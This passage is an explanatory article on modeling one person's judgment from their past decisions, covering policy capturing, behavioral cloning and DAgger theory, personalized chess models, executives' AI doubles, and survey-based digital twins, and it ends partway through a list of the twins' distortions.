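# Learning one person's judgment from their past decisions, and the limits of imitation

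## What does it mean to learn a person's judgment from their decisions?

Learning a person's judgment from their decisions means using a record of their past decisions to build a model that can handle new cases on their behalf. The principal is the person the system acts for and whose judgment it should follow. The decision log is the record of the cases the principal faced and what they decided. It sometimes also includes the options they had, their reasons and the outcomes. Agronomists tried this approach on corn judges in the 1910s, before there were computers. The US Air Force took it up for its personnel counselors around 1960, and in 2026 company executives are using language models, the AI systems that produce text, to make copies of themselves.

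A person's "judgment" can mean what they would decide, what they want, or what they would stand by after thinking it over. A model can get one of these right and the others wrong.

### A grant officer and her log

In an invented example, a foundation officer receives 1,000 requests for small grants in a year. An assistant reads them first and screens out 600. The officer reads the other 400 and approves 240. Each row of her log holds the amount, the applicant's record with the foundation, and the decision.

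| Request | Amount | Applicant's record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,500 | No earlier grants | Approved |
| B | $9,500 | No earlier grants | Declined |
| C | $6,000 | Two earlier grants, both reports filed | Approved |

This record leaves out the 600 requests that the assistant stopped, the officer's reasons, what happened to the money, and anything she noticed in an application that the log had no column for. The logging regime is the set of rules and habits that determine which decisions go into the log, in what form, and how much of what the principal saw and knew at the time is recorded.

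A policy is a rule that gives, for each case, a decision or the probability of each decision. Mathematicians write it π(d | x), the probability of decision d in case x. One policy for the officer would be to approve anything under $5,000 and, above that, only applicants who have had grants before and filed their reports. This reproduces all three rows. So does the much cruder policy of approving anything under $9,000, but the two give different decisions for a newcomer who asks for $8,000. It takes many more rows to tell them apart, and even then the officer may not have any such rule in her head. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), a mathematical treatment of imperfect decision-makers, splits the process in two. A recognition policy turns what a person observes into an internal state such as a belief, and a decision policy turns that state into an action.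 The row in the log would be the same whether the officer declined request B because she misread the application or because she distrusts newcomers with large budgets.

If she saw request B again a month later, she might approve it. Noise is variation like this in a person's decisions on the same case, with no stable rule behind it. Her log cannot show it directly because each request appears only once.

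Bias is a stable departure of a person's decisions from a stated standard, such as the outcomes they aim at or the rule they endorse, so it can't be identified from the log alone. Suppose that 100 of the 400 requests came from first-time applicants, and that she approved 30 of those and 210 of the other 300. The gap between 30% and 70% is a bias if the foundation's written rule forbids counting earlier grants and the requests are otherwise alike, but it may not be one if the rule calls for caution with newcomers.

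### What she would decide, what she wants, what she would endorse

Now a brass band that has never had a grant asks for $8,000 to buy instruments for children. The band comes from the town where the officer grew up.

She reads forty requests in an afternoon and decides mostly by the amount requested and the applicant's record. Over the year she has turned down nearly every first-time applicant who wanted more than $5,000, and she would turn this one down too. A model that learned her habits from the log would also decline the request, correctly predicting her decision.

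Yet she cares more about children learning music than about most of what the foundation pays for, and she is fond of the town. If she decided by what she wants, the band would get its $8,000.

Suppose instead that she sets the request aside for a quiet morning and telephones the band. She learns that a nearby shop could rent them instruments for a year for $3,000. She also thinks that an officer's home town should not affect a grant. She would then stand by a grant of $3,000. This is her endorsed judgment, the decision the principal would stand by after reflection and with the relevant facts. A model that has seen only "approved" and "declined" could not produce a decision to grant $3,000.

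The three presumably agree on most requests, in which case it doesn't matter which one a system aims at. The line between wanting and endorsing also isn't sharp, since people want, among other things, to act in ways they can approve of. But the distinction captures something that the usual vocabulary of decision analysis misses. Jarrett and colleagues list three kinds of analysis: descriptive (what does existing behavior look like?), normative (what would ideal behavior be?) and prescriptive (how can we move closer to the ideal?). Predicting the officer's decisions is descriptive. Normative analysis usually starts from a utility function, a numerical score for how much someone values each outcome, and her wants would supply it. The scheme has no obvious place for what she did on the quiet morning, when she rejected one of her own wants.

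There are three ways for a system to learn from her:

- Behavioral cloning trains a model to predict the decision from the case, and then uses its predictions as decisions.
- Preference inference works back from choices to the values that would explain them, given an assumption about how the person chooses.
- Asking means that the system stops and puts the case, or a question about it, to the principal before it acts.

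Cloning tries to predict what the officer would decide, while preference inference tries to identify what she wants. Preference inference depends heavily on the assumption about how she chooses. According to Jarrett and colleagues, the great majority of existing methods treat the person as an ideal decision-maker or close to one. On that assumption, the officer's hurried refusals would count as evidence that she does not much like new applicants. Her endorsed judgment is hardest to infer from the log because the log contains no reflection, and asking her may be the only way to prompt some.

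### The corn judges

An early attempt to model expert judgment concerned corn judging. Corn shows became popular in the United States around 1890 and peaked about 1910. Farmers brought their best ears, and judges scored them on length, girth, straightness of rows and other traits. According to *Corn and Corn-Growing* (Wallace and Bressman, 1923), the original idea was to give the prize to the sample that promised the greatest yield.

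In a study published in 1917, H. D. Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. According to *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong's (2001) review of this line of research, the experts largely agreed with one another. Hughes built a model of a typical expert, and its output closely followed the experts' ratings but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The model also showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In 1923, Wallace concluded from this work that jobs involving thinking could be studied, just as Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", had studied manual jobs such as handling pig iron.

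Hughes did not report how accurate the experts' own predictions were, so the study can't show whether the judges did better than their model. They may have seen something in an ear that was not measured. There is also some doubt about what Hughes himself believed. Etheridge (1921), in *Characters Connected With the Yield of the Corn Plant*, a bulletin of the Missouri experiment station, reports that Hughes thought his first year's results showed a close correlation between yield and the features that earned high marks on the score card. This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's account, though the two may draw on different stages of the work.

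Most of the evidence from corn yields went against the score card. In *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, Love and Wentz (1917) found that only the circumference of the seed ear had any significant relation to yield, and concluded that a show judge cannot pick high-yielding seed ears by their outward features. The Missouri station planted seed from seven types of ear, long and short, smooth and rough, and harvested 1,761 ears. After allowing for the soil, Etheridge found no significant differences in yield between the types. In Ohio, researchers spent ten years selecting one strain for longer ears and another for shorter ones, and the two yielded almost the same.

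Experienced judges came to agree closely on something nearly irrelevant to yield. Wallace and Bressman's explanation is that the men who drew up the early score cards assumed, as thoughtful farmers had for decades, that big, tightly packed ears meant big harvests. As the shows grew, hundreds of samples were almost equally good by the original card, so judges needed finer distinctions, and around 1900 they began to prefer kernels with a rough dent. Without noticing it, they thought more and more about such "fancy points". Wallace and Bressman wrote that by 1923 no one knew much about measuring the effect of an ear's features on yield, but it was "fairly easy to learn what type of corn will appeal to corn judges". The judges' ideal ear was ten inches long. Wallace and Bressman proposed a new card, based chiefly on field experiments in Iowa, that gave length only 5 points out of 100 and called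 for no more than seven inches.

The distinctions from the grant officer's case apply here too. The ratings show what the judges would decide, so a perfect copy of a judge from 1910 would have gone on choosing ten-inch ears. The judges wanted yield, and the new card is something like what they might have endorsed after seeing the field trial results.

### Policy capturing

The method came back in several fields in the 1960s. Armstrong writes that the researchers did not know of each other's work until the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed it in 1971. One group worked at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas, and its members' recollections are in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022).

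Joe Ward, one of them, explained where the idea came from. The Air Force had to assign people to jobs, and in the 1950s the group had recognized that this problem has the same mathematical form as a standard problem about transporting goods, which linear programming can solve. The solution needs a table of each person's value to the Air Force in each job, and everyone told the group that nobody knew those values. The group answered that, in that case, the Air Force did not need its many counselors and could assign people at random. Since the counselors probably were doing something useful, the group decided to "capture" their policy by fitting regression equations to their judgments, and to fill in the table with the predicted values. This method used what the counselors would decide as the measure of what the Air Force wanted.

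The usual equation, in Armstrong's notation, is

Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Each X is a cue, a piece of information the judge had. Y′ is the predicted judgment, and the statistician chooses the weights b so that the predictions come as close as possible to the judgments the judge actually made. For the grant officer, X₁ could be the amount and X₂ the number of earlier grants with a report on file, and the judgment would be coded as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Unlike an ordinary forecast, Y′ predicts the judge's opinion, and the actual outcome does not appear in the equation.

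In the early 1970s, Rorer's *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* summarized ten years of research showing that a simple linear equation predicted judges' decisions about as well as any more complicated model anyone had tried, and in most cases better than the judges could predict them themselves. But Rorer's group at the Oregon Research Institute also showed that this accuracy reveals little about how a person thinks. They programmed a computer to act as eleven different decision-makers, some of which followed rules that members of an admissions committee said they used, such as rejecting anyone with a single serious weakness. The group then analyzed the computer's decisions as if they came from a person whose method was unknown. Even when the computer had multiplied the cues together, a linear equation, which only adds weighted cues, reproduced the decisions with a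 correlation of 0.88.

Tom Stewart, a judgment researcher, disliked the name "policy capturing." "We don't capture anything, we analyze judgment," he wrote in 1995. He and others came to use "policy capturing" for modeling the judgments alone, and "judgment analysis" for also modeling what the judge is trying to get right, as the corn study did when it compared the ratings with the harvest. Without that comparison, the weight on ear length would have looked like expertise. Other researchers went further and replaced the judge with the equation, which they called judgmental bootstrapping. Goldberg, in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when the model will predict better than the person it is based on.

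### Executives and their doubles

In 2026 people are building such stand-ins for everyday use, mostly from words. Jeremy Allaire is the chief executive of Circle, which issues a stablecoin, a digital token whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. Sarah Kessler reported in June in The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) that he trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He built it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, at first to help him write drafts. He was so impressed that he opened the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to his more than 1,000 employees, who can talk to it before bringing something to him.

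If an employee tries out a proposal on the double, gets a discouraging answer and drops the idea, the double has in effect rejected it on Allaire's behalf. He will not hear of it, much as the grant officer does not hear of the 600 requests that her assistant screens out. So it matters whether the double's answers match what Allaire would do or what he would endorse. Interviews and public writing show how he explains himself to an audience, which is probably closer to what he would endorse than to what he would do with a particular budget request on a busy day. The internal communications may hold more of his actual decisions. His impression that the double captures how he thinks and writes is some evidence about its style and reasoning, but weak evidence about its decisions. Someone could test those by giving the same proposals to both Allaire and the double.

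Allaire can correct his double when he notices a mistake. Sensay, a start-up in the same article, plans to make AI versions of departing employees so that a company can keep consulting them. After the employee leaves, the company may have nobody to ask and must rely on whatever is in the record.

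## How does behavioral cloning of one person work?

Behavioral cloning treats the decision log as a set of worked examples. Training looks for the policy π that makes the logged decisions d as probable as possible, given the cases x. It maximizes

log π(d₁ | x₁) + log π(d₂ | x₂) + … + log π(dₙ | xₙ)

Many papers describe the same objective with the sign flipped, as minimizing the "log loss". The Air Force group fitted its regression equations in much the same way, using squared errors instead of log-probabilities. Cloning is appealing partly because nobody has to write the rule down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in the same way, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi,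 Block and colleagues, 2025) treats that as a special case of cloning.

Here are three candidate policies for the grant officer, with the probability that each one gives to what she actually decided:

| Policy | A (approved) | B (declined) | C (approved) | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve anything with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.94 |
| Weigh amount and record | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.69 |
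| Always approve under $9,000, never above | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rigid rule gets the best score, a perfect one, mainly because there are only three rows. Suppose the fourth row is an approved request for $9,500. The rigid rule gave that decision a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule is eliminated. A policy that gave approval a 20% chance loses only 1.61. Over 400 rows, the objective favors policies whose confidence matches the officer's consistency. If the model's only input is whether the applicant is new, the best-scoring probability of approval for newcomers is 0.30, because she approved 30 of 100 newcomers.

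The probabilities still have to be turned into decisions. A system that always takes the likelier decision will decline all 100 newcomers, yet agree with the officer on 70 of them. A system that approves each newcomer at random with probability 0.30 will fund about 30, but mostly not the ones she chose, so it will agree with her less often, on about 58.

### One-off decisions and chains of decisions

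Grant requests are close to one-off decisions, because whether the model approves one request has no effect on what the next one contains. A model that errs on 1% of requests makes about 4 errors in 400 and about 8 in 800.

But the requests share a budget. Suppose the officer always has about half her money left in July, and a copy of her approves slightly too much in the spring and reaches July with only a fifth left. The log has no decisions she made with so little money, so the copy has to guess in July, and a bad guess makes its situation in August even less like those in the log. Something similar can happen in a long correspondence with an applicant, where one clumsy letter from the copy may bring a kind of reply that the officer never had to answer. The standard example is a self-driving car that drifts slightly toward the edge of the road, where the human driver never went.

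Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical worst case. Let T be the number of decisions in the chain, which this literature calls the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the copy's average error rate per step on the cases that the person herself would reach. Until its first error, the copy only meets such cases. The chance that it errs somewhere in the chain is therefore at most Tε. After an error anything can happen, and the worst outcome is the full cost at every step, which comes to at most T. Multiplying the two gives

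extra cost ≤ T × Tε = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the maximum possible loss over 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. Actual bad cases are somewhat milder. If errors occur independently and the first one ruins that step and all later ones, the expected loss is about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous answer. When it has to build on its own answers, it is expected to make about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

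### DAgger

The bound improves a great deal if ε is the error rate on the cases that the copy itself reaches. To prove this, Ross and colleagues swap the person for the copy one step at a time. Imagine that the copy decides the first 40 steps and the officer the remaining 60, and compare this with the copy deciding 41 and the officer 59. The two arrangements differ in a single decision. On average the copy gets it wrong with probability ε. Let u be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost when the officer handles everything after it. Adding up all T swaps gives

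extra cost ≤ uTε

For the same error rate and horizon, with u = 1, the bound is 1 instead of 100, but it grows with u. If the copy overspends in March, the officer could make up for it by being strict in April, so u is small. If a letter permanently offends an important donor, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again 100.

A low error rate on the copy's own cases requires someone to say what the person would have done in them. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the procedure that Ross and colleagues proposed for this:

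1. The person decides some cases as usual, and the system trains a policy on them.
2. The system runs that policy for T steps and records every case that comes up.
3. The person goes through those cases and gives the decision she would have made in each.
4. The system adds her answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the system keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

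*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the person's task in step 3 as asking, "Do I agree with the learner's action?" If she doesn't, she supplies the right one. The algorithm also allows the person to take some of the decisions during step 2, because early policies make mistakes that lead to situations later ones would never reach. Ross and colleagues found, however, that the simple version often worked best.

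They prove that if the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss function. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the cases from all the rounds combined. These cases are more varied than those in the officer's log, so an error rate of 0.01 may be harder to reach than in plain cloning, and the comparison of 100 with 1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. In experiments, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

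This method can take a lot of the person's time. Taken literally, 100 rounds of 100 cases would require 10,000 judgments from the officer, 25 times as many as she made in a year. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but she would also have to judge situations she would never have gotten into, such as how to spend the last fifth of a budget in July when she would not have let it run so low. In robotics, too, correcting the policy can be difficult for the human. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching of control between the policy and the human makes it hard for the human to give good corrections. One variant, HG-DAgger, lets the human decide when to step in. Methods of this type tend to do well in experiments, even though a long stretch of human control may take the system far from the cases its policy would meet. Other variants query the expert only when the model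 is uncertain.

### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

For years the usual view was that cloning suffers from errors that grow with the square of the horizon and that asking the person is the cure. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with log loss can do much better. With probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

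The horizon T does not appear. The result holds under these assumptions:

- The person's policy belongs to the model class Π, the set of policies that training can choose from.
- The person is deterministic and always makes the same decision in the same case at the same step.
- Π contains a finite number of policies, |Π|. (This is for simplicity, and there are versions for infinite classes.)
- The total reward for a whole chain lies between 0 and R.
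- The log contains n complete chains, drawn independently while the person was deciding.

The bound has a hidden dependence on the horizon T if R or log |Π| grows with T. Keeping log |Π| from growing typically means using the same parameters at every step of the chain.

The classical argument bounds the chance of an error anywhere in a chain by multiplying the error rate per step by the number of steps, T, which can be very pessimistic. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, 63% of chains contain an error if the errors are scattered at random, but only 1% do if the copy is wrong throughout one chain in 100 and right in all the others. Log loss, summed over a chain's steps, measures how probable the whole chain is under the policy. A policy with scattered errors makes most of the logged chains improbable, so it scores worse than the person's own policy, which is also in the class. Foster and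 colleagues can therefore directly bound the chance that the copy departs from the person anywhere in the chain. Counting errors gives a similar guarantee when the fit is perfect, but slightly inexact training can bring back the horizon penalty with error counting and not with log loss.

For example, with a class of one million policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 140/n, so 1,400 chains bring it down to 0.1, whether each chain has 10 steps or 1,000. The difficulty with a single person is getting enough chains. If a chain is a year of decisions on one budget, the officer's log contains only one chain.

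When every step carries its own reward, R grows with T, so the loss grows too, but only linearly, as with DAgger in favorable cases. Foster and colleagues also prove that under their assumptions no method can do better in every case, including methods that query the person. Their result is weaker for people who vary. If the officer sometimes approves and sometimes declines the same request, the loss shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it can take four times as many chains. With rewards at every step, the number of chains needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

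In their experiments, varying the chain length from 50 to 500 steps made little difference to how well a copy controlled a simulated walking figure, and longer chains helped in the Atari game Beamrider. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, the copy did worse on longer strings, because they call for a more complex policy. The experts were neural networks, and each copy had the same architecture as its expert but started from random weights, so the expert's policy was in the model class by construction.

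### Is a person's policy in the model class?

Nobody can guarantee that this assumption holds for a person. For the officer, it requires that some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly her probability of approval in every case, from the inputs the model receives. Suppose she pays attention to the tone of the cover letter, which is missing from the log. The model can treat this as noise in one-off decisions, but not in a chain of decisions about the same applicant, because the tone of the first letter keeps influencing her at every later step. She may also become stricter after a run of approvals or when she is tired, and the foundation may change its guidelines in June. Rohatgi and colleagues describe two mismatches of this kind, in which the person has information that the model lacks, or decides based on the whole history while the model uses only the current case.

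A larger class that takes the whole history as input is more likely to contain her policy. But its log |Π| is also larger, so learning requires more chains, and she will only produce a limited number.

If the class doesn't contain the person's policy, the error can again depend on the horizon T. Rohatgi and colleagues construct problems in which the class contains a good approximation to the person's policy, but cloning with log loss picks a policy with a larger error than that approximation, by a factor that grows with T. They measure error by the squared distance between the two distributions over chains. They prove that any objective that adds up losses step by step has this problem. Another estimator avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical. When the approximation is close to the person's policy in a stricter sense, Foster and colleagues still obtain a bound that doesn't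 depend on T.

Cloning can also fail on one-off decisions. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model into an expert by reinforcement learning, then cloned it into a copy of the model it came from, which guaranteed that the student could represent the expert. On arithmetic puzzles and math problems, cloning matched the expert. Training on the student's own answers, with the expert scoring each one, was neither more accurate nor faster than cloning. When they used a much stronger outside model as the expert for one set of problems, cloning fell well short of the expert. They prove that this can happen even with a single decision, because the expert may rarely produce the answers that the student is able to learn. Similarly, an officer who writes subtle letters leaves few plain ones for a small model to copy.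 Scoring would be hard to use with her, because the expert has to report the probability that it would have produced the student's answer, and no officer can do that for a letter.

People also make random errors, and the goal may be to match the person without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a reply to the 2024 result that shares one of its authors. If a share η of the decisions at each step is noise, their bound on the number of chains that cloning needs grows by a factor of (1 − η)^−(T+2), and they show that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For T = 100 steps, the factor is about 2.8 when 1% of decisions are noise, about 190 at 5% and about 46,000 at 10%. The problem does not arise if the system may reproduce the officer's errors along with everything else.

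Querying the noisy expert on the student's own cases reduces the exponential growth to polynomial growth. The loss function also matters. In an experiment on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with 20% noise, cloning learned nothing, nor did two standard methods that query the expert, even after more than a million interactions. The version that Sriraman and colleagues designed reached perfect accuracy.

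All this applies to choices from a list, such as approve or decline. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Learning from a few hundred decisions

The officer's 400 decisions are very few for training a model from scratch. The simplest remedy is to put the log into a language model's prompt and ask what she would decide about the next request, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The model already has general information about grant applications from its original training, so the log only needs to show what is particular to her. A drawback is that a rule in a prompt does not change when the user's later reactions contradict it (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy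 Models*).

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by continuing to train it on the person's decisions. This is costly for every user, and impossible when the company behind the model does not allow access to the parameters. Fine-tuning on too little data can also make the model worse, as happened in chess.

Maia is a neural network that predicts the chess moves people make instead of the best moves. When researchers fine-tuned it on individual players, its predictions improved only for players with about 5,000 games, and they got worse for players with 1,000. Tang, Jiao and colleagues estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) that 5,000 games take around 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of players on the site Lichess have played that many. Their system, Maia4All, needs 20 games from a player.

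The system starts from Maia-2, a single network for all skill levels. Maia-2 represents each band of player ratings by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network receives along with the board position. Tang and colleagues gave each of many frequent players, the "prototypes", a separate embedding and trained the whole network on their games. Another network compares a new player's 20 games with the prototypes and finds the most similar ones. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding. The system then adjusts only this embedding to fit the player's own moves, using log loss.

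Tang and colleagues tested this on 110 players whose earlier games they mostly withheld:

| Model | Moves predicted, 20 games | Moves predicted, 500 games | Perplexity, 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.32% | 51.32% | 5.45 |
| Maia-2 | 51.46% | 51.46% | 4.53 |
| Maia-2 tuned directly on the player | 51.89% | 51.95% | 4.50 |
| Maia4All | 53.22% | 53.65% | 4.30 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss. A perplexity of 4.30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely moves.

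Modeling the individual matches less than two percentage points more moves than Maia-2, and going from 20 games to 500 adds less than half a point. Most of what the system can predict about a player comes from other players' games. Tang and colleagues reply that a player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model would match far fewer than 100% of them. Maia is only about five points better at matching amateurs' moves than Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which was not built to imitate anyone. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the percentage of matched moves because it doesn't account for the natural variation in a player's choices. Perplexity accounts for it better because it uses the probability that the model gave to the move the player chose.

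The results also depend on how much of the model the system adjusts. Tuning the entire network gave 52.97% with 20 games, slightly worse than tuning the embedding alone, and 53.95% with 500 games, slightly better.

Chess suits this method well. Twenty games contain about 800 usable positions, twice the number of decisions in the officer's log, and the record of a game shows the same board the player saw. Lichess also has games from millions of other players to learn from, whereas an assistant for a grant officer would need the logs of many other grant officers. The general approach also works outside chess. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Decision Modeling*, first look for a formula that describes how a group of people values its options, then use a language model to adapt it to one person. On choices about travel and vaccination, this raised the F1 score, a measure of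 accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, by at least 6.5% over the best competing method. Removing either stage made the predictions clearly worse.

Jin and colleagues' system, FABLE, leaves the language model frozen and adds a small policy model for each user. The policy model selects how the agent handles a task: whether it consults its memory of the user, whether it looks something up or asks a question, and how it presents the answer. After each task, it receives a single score between −1 and 1 for that combination of choices. It starts from a fixed default and learns only how the user's preferences differ from it. What it learns about one choice carries over to other combinations, so a user who dislikes needless questions doesn't have to show this again for every setting of memory and style. It can't change permissions or mandatory confirmations, even to experiment.

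On a benchmark with four types of task, FABLE raised the personalized reward by 0.077 and the match with a simulated user's preferred answer length by 0.281, compared with the same language model alone. The experiment was inconclusive on whether FABLE completed more tasks. FABLE learns from reactions to what the agent did, not from past decisions, so it is not a clone. It could learn from the grant officer's feedback that she wants to see an applicant's old reports before a draft decision, but the language model or the officer would still have to decide whether to fund the brass band.

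## How closely can a model predict one person's decisions?

Given 20 of a chess player's games, Maia4All predicted about 53% of the player's moves. Language models given a person's answers to hundreds of survey questions score about 72% when predicting that person's answers to others. A chess position usually offers dozens of legal moves, while many survey questions have only a few options, one of which most people choose, so the higher score doesn't show that people are more predictable in surveys than in chess.

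A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the scores of three other predictors: the person's most common answer, a model of the average person, and the person's own answers on a second occasion. The third score measures test-retest consistency, which is how often someone gives the same answer when they face the same case again.

### What to compare a score with

The grant officer approved 240 of 400 requests, so a program that always predicts "approve" is right 60% of the time.

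Now suppose that she has a usual answer to every request, and that she gives it 90% of the time. (This fits her log if her usual answer is "approve" for 250 requests and "decline" for 150, because 225 + 15 = 240.) If she went through the whole pile again, having forgotten the first round, her two decisions on a request would agree whenever both were usual or both unusual:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

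The best possible predictor gives her usual answer every time and scores 90%. It does better than her own second sitting because it adds no noise. This may partly explain why, in Rorer's summary, simple equations mostly predicted judges' decisions better than the judges could.

Suppose a clone of the officer scores 72%:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by her consistency | Share of the distance from 60% to 90% |
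|---|---|---|---|
| Always "approve" | 60% | 73% | 0% |
| Clone | 72% | 88% | 40% |
| Her own second sitting | 82% | 100% | 73% |
| Her usual answer every time | 90% | 110% | 100% |

The clone is further from being able to replace her than its score of 88% of human consistency suggests. Always guessing "approve" gets 73% on the same scale, and the clone has covered only 12 of the 30 points between that guess and the best possible score.

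The 90% ceiling depends on how her noise is spread across the requests. If she were completely certain about 64% of them and tossed a coin for the rest, she would still agree with herself 82% of the time, but no predictor could expect to do better than 82%. For yes-or-no decisions, 82% consistency is compatible with any ceiling from 82% to 90%. If she remembers her first answers, she will look more consistent than she is.

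The foundation could estimate her consistency by putting 100 old requests back into her pile with the names changed. If 82 of her new decisions matched her original ones, the margin of error would still be 7 or 8 points either way.

Comparing the clone with a model of the average person shows whether it has learned anything about her in particular. If a model of a typical grant officer predicts 70% of her decisions without access to her log, then almost all of the clone's 72% accuracy reflects knowledge of grant officers in general. In the same comparison for chess, Maia4All was less than two percentage points ahead of a model of typical players.

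### Twins made from interviews and questionnaires

A digital twin is a model, now usually a language model, built to answer as one particular person would. In the best-known test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, on topics ranging from their life stories to their views on current issues. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To make each twin, the researchers put their data on a person into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

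The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85% on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a share of the participants' own consistency, not a rate of agreement, and that twins given only demographic facts reached about 70% on the same scale. A later revision, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, reports the agreement itself:

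| Predictor | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant two weeks later | 79.5% |

The twins given only demographic facts did little better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. The twins given both the interview and the survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. This is good evidence that a rich record of one person can add information that a demographic profile lacks.

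Some of these predictions required little insight. Participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions in their interviews, even after the researchers removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The answers to about four in ten more could be inferred from what participants said. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops simulations of this kind.

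*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset built for the same purpose. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other matters. The researchers held back 17 tasks for testing, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgment, and repeated them in the last session. On a yes-or-no question, a prediction is accurate if it matches the person's answer. On a scale, accuracy is 1 minus the error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

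The twins scored 71.72%, random guessing 59.17%, and the participants' own second answers 81.72%. Toubia and colleagues report the ratio of the twins' score to the participants' as 87.67%. These numbers are very close to the officer's, but the 59% baseline comes from guessing at random instead of always giving the same sensible answer. This matters when answers lie on a scale. If people's answers were spread evenly along it, random guesses would score about 67%, while always choosing the middle would score 75%.

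Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicted each participant's answer to a question using the average answer of the other participants. This constant guess beat the language model in Twin-2K-500 and three other datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In the officer's example, these twins are like a clone that scores less than 60%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because they can attempt a question that nobody has answered yet, while the average requires other people's answers. But that advantage is of little help to someone who wants a model of one particular person.

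Newer language models are about as accurate as earlier ones. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0% for several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks.

### Nineteen new studies

Another drawback of the classic experiments in Twin-2K-500 is that language models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same participants back for 19 more studies, many with new material. These covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article.

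| Predictor | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model given demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Twin given all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full twins and a model given 14 demographic facts did not differ significantly in accuracy. Correlation improved more than accuracy did. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people, separately for each outcome, so it measures whether people whose twins give higher answers also give higher answers themselves.

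Their example shows how one measure can improve without the other. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts predicts 3 for both. The full twins predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the twins rank the two people correctly. This could help a foundation learn which of its officers is stricter, but it's much less useful for predicting what one officer will do with one request.

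Peng and colleagues also describe five ways in which the twins distort the people they represent:

- *Insufficient individuation.* On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the same language model with no personal information than to those of its own human.
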